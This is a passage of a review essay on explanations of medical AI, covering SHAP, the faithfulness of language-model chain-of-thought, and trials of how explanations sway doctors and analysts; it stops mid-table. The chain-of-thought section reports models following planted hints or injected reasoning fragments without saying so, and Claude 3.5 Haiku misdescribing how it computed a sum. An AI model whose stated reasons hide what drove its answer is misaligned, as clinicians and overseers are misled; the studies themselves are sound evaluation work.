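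He keeps interventions. The output still depends on the input, and the function on the training data, so statements about what would have happened otherwise still make sense. He goes through Woodward's four conditions with the word "cause" removed and finds that changes to a model can meet them. He then has to explain why the dependence seems to run one way. Lactate explains the score rather than the reverse, yet counterfactual software works backwards from a desired score to an input, and training data can sometimes be recovered from a finished model. He answers that any computer running the model has to process the input before it can produce the output. That is sensible, but the direction then comes from the physical machine, which he had set aside.

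One benefit of his reading is that it allows explanations by constraint, which show that something was mathematically bound to happen. Buijsman's example is a theorem that three common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases, which explains why developers keep finding trade-offs between them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attribution seems to be another example. It explains why SHAP can fail to show how a score responds to lactate, and does so better than any causal account of one network would.

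Someone who edits an entry and reruns the model would follow the same procedure and expect the same result under either reading. The readings differ when something breaks, because Buijsman's equivalence between the function and the computer that runs it holds only without bugs or faulty hardware. If a faulty update starts swapping two laboratory values, a patient's score may jump overnight even though the function that the developers trained is unchanged. A doctor who asks why the score jumped needs to hear about the update.

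## Written reasoning from language models

A doctor can paste the pneumonia patient's record into a language model, ask whether the patient needs intensive care, and within seconds get an answer with several paragraphs of reasons in the doctor's vocabulary. How well those reasons describe what produced the answer depends on when the model wrote them and whether the same model gave the answer.

### Before the answer, after it, or from another model

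A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. If the model works through the case before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought, its answer can depend on the written steps. This reasoning is faithful if the answer does depend on it and it leaves out nothing important. The model's design guarantees neither, because the model also receives the patient's record and can take the answer directly from there.

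A reason that a model gives after answering cannot have shaped the answer. It could still be accurate if the network kept usable information about its own calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the reason was wrong. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 by combining addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, and left out the lookup table.

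In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested more generally whether models have inside knowledge of this sort. They trained each of two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own answers and, separately, the other model's answers. A model with private access to its own workings should predict its own answers better than the other model can with the same training, but the other model did just as well. Larger models may differ, and earlier studies had conflicting results.

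A separate model wrote the rationales that clinicians ranked highest in Hou and Wang's study. Such rationales can be faithful only if the model writing them has evidence about the model that gave the answer. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that collects this evidence by editing the prompt and rerunning the original model. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The system's explanation, that the input names caused the error, is causal and comes with the experiments that support it. Each investigation costs a dollar or two.

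Readers cannot easily tell these kinds of text apart. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed online participants DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Some participants also saw the reasoning R1 wrote before answering, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards. Participants rated the argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, and R1's own reasoning only 57% of the time. In their commercial systems, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

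### What faithful reasoning requires

Barez and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a written step would change the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the steps and not from something else.
- **Completeness:** the text discloses every critical factor.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets standards such as logical correctness.

Suppose a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, but then adds 5, 12 and 13 and gets the correct answer, 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the 13 must have come from somewhere else.

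Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, but then list it among the conditions that are jointly necessary. It fits better as a test of a justification, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still accurate. The other three conditions matter in practice because many researchers already assume that models meet them. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, central claims depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate such reasoning.

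### Planting a hint

The most common test of completeness puts something in the prompt that ought not to matter:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option, since the hint very probably caused the change.
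4. Count how many of the accompanying texts acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the answer in that position on the next question, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints it had followed, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

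Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 newer or comparable models with 498 questions, and got 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint, and on who decided what counts as acknowledgement. Young used two methods, one in which the model Claude Sonnet 4 judged every text, and one that combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models:

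| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
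| **All cases** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

The two figures for the professor differ so much because a text can mention the professor's view and then argue for the same answer as if independently. A keyword search counts the mention, while a stricter judge checks whether the argument relied on it. DeepSeek R1 scored 75% here, almost twice its earlier figure, and Young's hints were more explicit than those in the earlier study. A model therefore has no single, fixed faithfulness rate.

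By a rough keyword count, the reasoning before the answer mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A doctor who reads only the answer will therefore usually see no mention of the hint. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and suppress it, but a keyword count can't show suppression, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it.

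Medical questions give similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a wrong hint to 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases, and the other two models' almost never did. The automatic search could have missed subtle mentions. But the 2023 method of always placing the right answer at B in the examples now had almost no effect.

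Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If told that a professor favours B, a model might write an argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. The text would have helped produce the answer, but it would leave out why the model argued for B. In tests on three small models, they found that hints could influence answers through text that did not mention the hints.

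They also found that if a model tried the same question 16 times, at least one text would often mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90%. But if each attempt has the same chance, a rate of only 13% per text would produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a doctor normally reads one text. "Incomplete" seems a fair description of a text that leaves out the hint, but the hint is what the doctor would need to know about.

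### Altering the steps or the evidence

Another way to test the text is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole text with three dots, but only in cases that had failed the hint test. In many of their settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting, in 60%. Where the answer changed, the written reasoning had affected it, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

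*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reverses the hint test by inserting a fragment of text into the model's reasoning. One fragment was an instruction to omit Einstein from an answer that would normally include him, on the grounds that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The fragments changed the outputs, and the models did not disclose their influence.

Two medical studies altered the evidence cited in models' written reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote a phrase from the question for every step of its reasoning, then blacked out one phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then removed each concept from the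 question in turn. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23% of cases.

These low figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has at least two of its four signs, and a patient has all four. Removing any one sign leaves three, so the diagnosis never changes, even though the model uses all four. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time misses such combinations. Redundancy could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that deletions mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suspect shortcuts, but easy questions may instead contain more clues than anyone needs. Some changes in answers may also be noise. In one case about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the researchers only reworded the question.

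Afolabi and colleagues also say that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but their own figures show that accuracy fell by one to five points. The confusion comes from comparing the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers that they spoiled, even though the two groups differed greatly in size. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones.

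### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

None of these tests measures whether the text helps an expert. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists each diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, which gave 2,020 diagnoses. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses freely instead of choosing from a list. The study randomly assigned 24 of them to work without a model. The rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

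- a short output of about 63 words, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation (24 radiologists);
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief comment (30 radiologists);
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about 189 words long (23 radiologists).

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short output (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). The paper's abstract gives these percentage-point differences as percentages.

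Part of the advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote step by step, 15 with the short output, and 13 with the list when only the top diagnosis counted. The step-by-step group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice and its explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit. They point out that this leaves out the cases in which the model's help mattered most. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantages over the short output and the list were no longer significant at the 5% level. The evidence that step-by-step output is better than no model is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than a short output.

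Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning worked because radiologists could check it and so judge whether to follow the advice. Radiologists can check reasoning against the case even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In the paper's example, GPT-4 names an eye cancer before giving its reasons, so the reasons may not have produced the diagnosis. One reason is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description records only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. A radiologist who compared the two would see that no laboratory result had confirmed the diagnosis, although it was correct.

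If checking explained the benefit, the step-by-step group should have been better at rejecting bad advice, and more suspicious of advice with a faulty explanation. The study recorded how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | Its explanation | Short output | List (top diagnosis) | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
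| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Doctors who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses much more often than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. Compared with the short output, the reasoning made no difference to rejection, but doctors accepted more of the right diagnoses. This gain was largest when the explanation contained errors, which is hard to reconcile with careful checking of each step. However, the groups saw different errors, and only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong. A radiologist may also recognise a correct diagnosis despite a bad reason for it. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so doctors in this study would have been more accurate if they had simply copied its answers.

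### Does visible reasoning invite deference?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that written reasoning can discourage readers from checking a system's answer. Text that weighs options and revises assumptions makes a system appear to think. If readers also believe that machines are more objective or better informed than themselves, they may adopt the system's view instead of weighing it as one more piece of evidence. In an earlier study they cite, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

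This argument is conceptual, not experimental. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that deference depends on the reader and the task, and mention dermatology experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

Palod and colleagues' study is a more direct test, though its participants were high-school graduates. The researchers chose problems that the participants were unlikely to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. With no explanation, participants accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. The other model's one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers to 74% and of wrong ones to 58%.

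Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for R1's reasoning and support it only weakly for the one-sided argument. Each group of 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a rise of four points is about four answers. The deference argument fits better with how participants judged answers when they found R1's reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the reasoning unhelpful.

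### When every written step is true

Suppose the referring doctor wrote "probably needs intensive care" in the pneumonia patient's record, and the language model simply follows that note. Its written explanation omits the note and gives other reasons, all true: the patient's oxygen is low, the lactate is high, and patients with both often die. If the doctor had recommended an ordinary ward, the model would have recommended the ward and written, also truthfully, that the patient is alert and has a stable blood pressure.

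A doctor who checks every step will find nothing wrong with either text. Checking still helps, because low oxygen and high lactate are real grounds for concern no matter why the model listed them, and a doctor who had overlooked the lactate would benefit from reading about it. But checking catches only false steps, and here true steps could support either recommendation, so the doctor can't determine which one is right by confirming that the steps are true.

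The doctor may also count one opinion twice. Suppose that intensive care is right for half of such patients, and that the referring doctor and the model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the model is only repeating the note, the figure is still 80%. Nothing in the text shows which of these applies. Deference would make the mistake more likely, but a careful doctor could make it too, because confirming every step gives the doctor more reason to feel reassured.

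Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. That seems too strong here, since the doctor would also lose the useful reminder about the lactate. Asking for the best case for each option would help more. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest acceptance rate for wrong answers in any group. Deleting the note and running the model again, which applies the hint test to a single patient, would also help. If the recommendation changes, the doctor knows that it depended on the note, but the doctor has to suspect the note first. Software could instead leave out each part of the record in turn, but if the referring doctor's opinion appeared in two places, the recommendation might stay the same after every deletion.

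## Experiments on how explanations change expert decisions

Planting a hint or deleting a note tests only the model. To learn whether an explanation improves doctors' decisions, researchers have to test doctors, giving some the advice with an explanation and others the advice alone. The results depend heavily on how the researchers score a doctor's change of mind.

### Weight of advice and appropriate reliance

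Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood for an operation. A model advises four, and the surgeon settles on three. Weight of advice is the change in the expert's answer divided by the gap between the first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The surgeon scores (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. An expert who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The formula does not include the number of units the patient needed, so the surgeon scores 0.5 whether the patient needed four units and the surgeon moved halfway to the right answer, or the patient needed two and the surgeon moved halfway to a mistake.

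Whether reliance is appropriate depends on the right answer. For a diagnosis, researchers can count how often experts adopt right advice and reject wrong advice, as Chanda and colleagues did with skin disease. For a number, researchers have to decide how close an answer must be to count as right. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition that avoids this choice by comparing the model's answer with the expert's own first answer. Experts rely on the model if their second answer is closer to the model's than their first was. This reliance is appropriate if the model's answer was closer to the truth than the expert's first answer, and it is over-reliance if the model's answer was further away. Under-reliance is failing to move towards a model that was closer to the truth.

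The definition depends only on the direction in which the expert moves, not on where the expert ends up, as Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the patient needs three units, the surgeon first estimates two and the model predicts five. Because the model is further from the truth, a surgeon who moves from two to three counts as over-relying on it, even though three is correct.

A weight of advice can also be too high or too low on average. If the expert's errors and the model's errors are independent and neither leans to one side, the weight that gives the smallest squared error is:

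best weight = E² / (E² + M²)

Here E is the typical size of the expert's errors and M is the typical size of the model's. The best weight for the model's advice is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.8 if the expert's errors are twice as large. Giving the advice more weight is therefore an improvement only if experts were giving it too little before.

### Blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw a system's advice and decided again. The advice came in three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six vignettes, and the researchers varied the order of the formats so that practice would not favour one.

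The average weight of advice differed by seniority and department:

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (in advanced training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (in earlier training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
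| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The trial's other averages imply that the striking faculty figures come from only 11 participants, and that 43 participants were residents. For all 63 participants, the weight of advice works out to about 0.50, 0.61 and 0.73. In the surgical departments, which had about 20 participants, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

The third format added an interpretation to everything in the second. The extra 0.12 could come from the information in the interpretation, its ordinary clinical language, or there being more to read. A fourth format with the interpretation but no chart would have helped to separate these possible causes. The trial supports adding an interpretation to a SHAP chart if the aim is to get doctors to accept more advice.

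The trial's published summary doesn't show whether doctors should accept more of the advice, because it gives no separate results for wrong advice. The trial's outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and all four could rise if an explanation persuaded doctors to follow wrong advice.

The source of advice can also affect how much weight experts give it. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon. They gave a weight of 0.44 to advice from an algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician, a gap about as large as the difference the SHAP chart made for blood orders.

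### A random explanation that raised trust

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians in Vienna to rate the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physicians read the chart, gave a rating, saw a computed probability and gave a second rating. They believed two artificial intelligence systems were advising them, but both systems gave the same predefined figure for each patient. One system also displayed a graphic of the factors that had supposedly influenced the figure most. The researchers had generated the values in the graphic at random, and some of the factors were fictional.

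The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the graphic and 0.31 with it, a difference that was not significant. Yet when asked at least eight months after the sessions how far they had trusted each system, the physicians gave a median rating of 4 out of 10 to the system without explanations and 7 to the one with them. Only some of the physicians remembered the systems well enough to answer.

The physicians may have ignored the graphic, or read it and disliked it. Laxar and colleagues think the second is more likely, because some participants questioned factors that the graphic listed. If they are right, the trial is modest evidence that doctors notice bad explanations. The trial is also a reason not to use trust ratings to predict behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported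 trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance.

In the Vienna study, the physicians did not change their rating at all in 30% of cases, and in the rest, the median weight they gave the advice was 0.5. They mostly either dismissed the advice or moved about halfway toward it, so the overall median of 0.33 reveals little about individual decisions.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

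The most realistic experiment outside medicine took place at a large online retailer. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports how three professional fraud analysts handled real past transactions. The retailer's model scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000, and analysts mostly review those between 500 and 617, where the score is least decisive. They can approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

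The analysts judged 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. In the first, they saw only the transaction data, and in the second, they also saw the model's score. In three others, they saw the data, the score and the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models. The last two conditions used placebo explanations, one made up of randomly chosen features and the other of irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

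Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the money lost through wrong decisions as well as accuracy. They counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times its value, to cover refunds, lost goods, penalties and the further fraud it may attract. They assumed that blocking a genuine $100 purchase costs $80 on average, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer who would have brought in another $300. They then divided the total loss by what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right.

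| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

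The score made analysts faster and more accurate. It hardly changed the money lost, because analysts blocked fewer genuine purchases but caught about the same share of frauds. None of the three attribution methods differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or money lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

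The analysts were more confident in their decisions with real explanations than with either the score alone or the placebos, but their results did not change.

An earlier study with the same three analysts and the same methods attributed an improvement in accuracy to the explanations. But half the transactions in that study were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues' design is closer to the real job, so their result deserves more weight.

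This experiment does not rule out an effect of attribution. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, or about 75 per condition. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38 to 41% with an attribution, a difference of about eight transactions, which could easily be chance. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to skip that part of the screen before the placebos appeared.

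### Whether clinicians can read the chart

Attribution might fail to help because people misread it. One cardiologist interviewed by Haas and colleagues admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested whether 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians could interpret SHAP values for real patients' data. Each clinician completed eight assessments, for a total of 240. They read the SHAP values correctly in 235 and said in all 240 that the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP.

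Misreading therefore seems an unlikely cause, at least when the display is well designed. But a clinician can correctly read that lactate added 30 points and still wrongly predict how the score would change if the lactate entry were normal. The study mainly measured correct reading and self-reported understanding, so it gives little indication of whether the 30 clinicians would have treated any patient differently.

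*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, but few of them showed how the explanation would change what clinicians do.

### Opposite effects on different experts

Nicolson and colleagues tried out their measure of reliance with nine sonographers and one obstetrics trainee, who estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart: first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The model was adapted from ProtoPNet, so the explanation paired regions of the image with regions of training images that the model treated as similar.

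The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not significant, and neither were the increases in appropriate reliance, from 65.8% to 69.2%, and in the weight of advice, from 0.65 to 0.71.

The model's average error was 9.4 days. If its errors were independent of the participants', the best weight would have been about 0.86 (23.5² ÷ (23.5² + 9.4²)). On this rough calculation, the participants gave the model too little weight, and the explanations led them to give it slightly more. Nicolson and colleagues likewise found that under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance in the final stage. Practice could also explain part of the change, since everyone went through the stages in the same order.

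Individual results varied widely around the averages. Between the second and third stages, six participants improved and four got worse. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", stopped looking at its predictions, and became less accurate by 4.4 days. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. Nothing the researchers had asked about beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve.

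None of the ten had training in this exact task, because sonographers normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements. Judging moles is a more familiar task for dermatologists, and an experiment with 76 of them found a benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the system gave explanations in terms that dermatologists use. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for melanomas and for harmless moles, was 79.9% with the system's prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it is the clearest for experts in any of these studies. Here too the effects varied. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

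An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses. That added confidence would help the 34 who improved, but could do harm if the 20 who got worse gained it too.

### Four forms of explanation for skin disease

The largest comparison of different forms is also from dermatology. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed people a model's diagnosis in one of four ways:

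- the bare prediction with the model's confidence;
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map;
- the prediction with three similar training images that had the same diagnosis;
- the prediction with a written explanation from a language model.

*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures here are from the preprint. The published abstract has the same numbers of participants and the same main contrast between laypeople and physicians.

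The first experiment had 623 laypeople tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each judged 12 images, and the model was right about exactly ten of them. Without help, they were right 69.7% of the time, and with the model, 75.8%. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
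| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The forms of explanation that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People seem to have responded to how persuasive an explanation was and to have had little ability to tell a good one from a bad one. The similar images could not have helped them notice an error, because the search returned only images that agreed with the prediction.

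Text still gave the best overall result because the model was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, text would beat the bare prediction as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)). Text is therefore the best choice for these laypeople if only the number of correct answers matters, but someone who worries more about missed melanomas than about unnecessary appointments would want separate figures for each kind of mistake.

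The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of typing their own diagnoses for pictures of skin conditions. The pictures covered four main diseases and 30 others. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% with it.

The bare prediction helped clinicians most, raising their accuracy by 25.8 points, while language-model text raised it by 17.7. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. That is true of the averages, but the prediction's 8.1-point lead over text was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point lead for the bare prediction to a 4.4-point lead for text. Removing written explanations from doctors' screens on this evidence would be premature.

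One advantage of text explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than with no AI, even when the prediction was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians thought harder because they were cautious about language models. This is possible, but the study did not measure how hard they thought.

Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy in any of the four groups, but the physicians would have had few right answers to lose. Each saw two or three wrong predictions, so at an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, all 153 together would have had only about 44 right answers on those cases. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as resilience that comes with expertise. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more, which is better evidence that experience helps. Even so, the study can't show that physicians would hold on to a correct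 diagnosis of a disease they know well.

GPT-4V, which was already old when the study came out, wrote the explanations. A separate classifier made the diagnoses, and Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to explain each one, whether it was right or wrong. They say their instructions may also have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model would probably write more fluently, which might make wrong advice even more convincing. Letting the language model disagree with the classifier could make wrong advice less convincing, but the study did not test such a system.

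### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of the decisions. In half the conditions, participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. In the other half, they saw the model's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the model's diagnosis hidden.

By the second round, accuracy was almost the same whether or not participants had seen the model first, for both laypeople and physicians. The orders differed in how many participants were deferential, which Xu and colleagues defined as getting wrong every case that the model got wrong. Seeing the model first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, for those who saw language-model text. With about 19 physicians in each of the eight groups,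 that is a difference of three or four people.

Someone who never looked at the model's diagnosis could also be classified as deferential, because they could get both wrong-advice cases wrong by not knowing the answers. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of doing so (0.885²). Xu and colleagues report that deferential participants had lower accuracy to begin with, and conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but weaker participants would be more likely to be classified as deferential even if they ignored the model completely.

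According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, instead uses the ​​phrase "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a pull towards the first answer a person sees. The weaker wording is fairer to the data. Asking doctors to commit to a view first is still a sensible precaution, because it leaves a record of their independent judgement and adds little work when there is time, though the extra step could matter more in an emergency.

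The order also affects how far the other experiments apply to real hospitals. Calculating a weight of advice requires a first answer, so the blood trial, the Vienna study and the ultrasound study all had experts decide before they saw the advice. On a ward, the score of 67 may already be on the screen when the doctor opens the pneumonia patient's record. If seeing advice first increases deference, these experiments underestimate how much doctors follow advice in practice.

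### Testing explanations with bad advice

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe the theoretical case for clinical explanations, which is that they give physicians context for a recommendation and so help them reject an unsafe one. An experiment can test this only if some of its advice is bad. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse. They also cite work in which explanations did not reveal that a model was using a spurious correlation. In another study they mention, clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to its influence on their prescriptions.

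Xu and colleagues discuss an experiment by Groh and colleagues that varied the quality of the model instead of the explanation. Physicians diagnosing skin disease are on average less accurate for patients with dark skin. This gap narrowed when physicians used a model that was right 84% of the time, but widened when the model was right only 47% of the time. A poor model can therefore harm one group of patients more than one would expect from the average accuracy.

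A model's consistent bias is harder for experts to catch than random errors in a vignette, which often clash with the rest of the case. If the pneumonia model always added points for one ward and the chart attributed those points to lactate, each inflated score would come with a sensible reason.

### Which differences between forms survive

The experiments differ in what they held constant and in what they counted as success:

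| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
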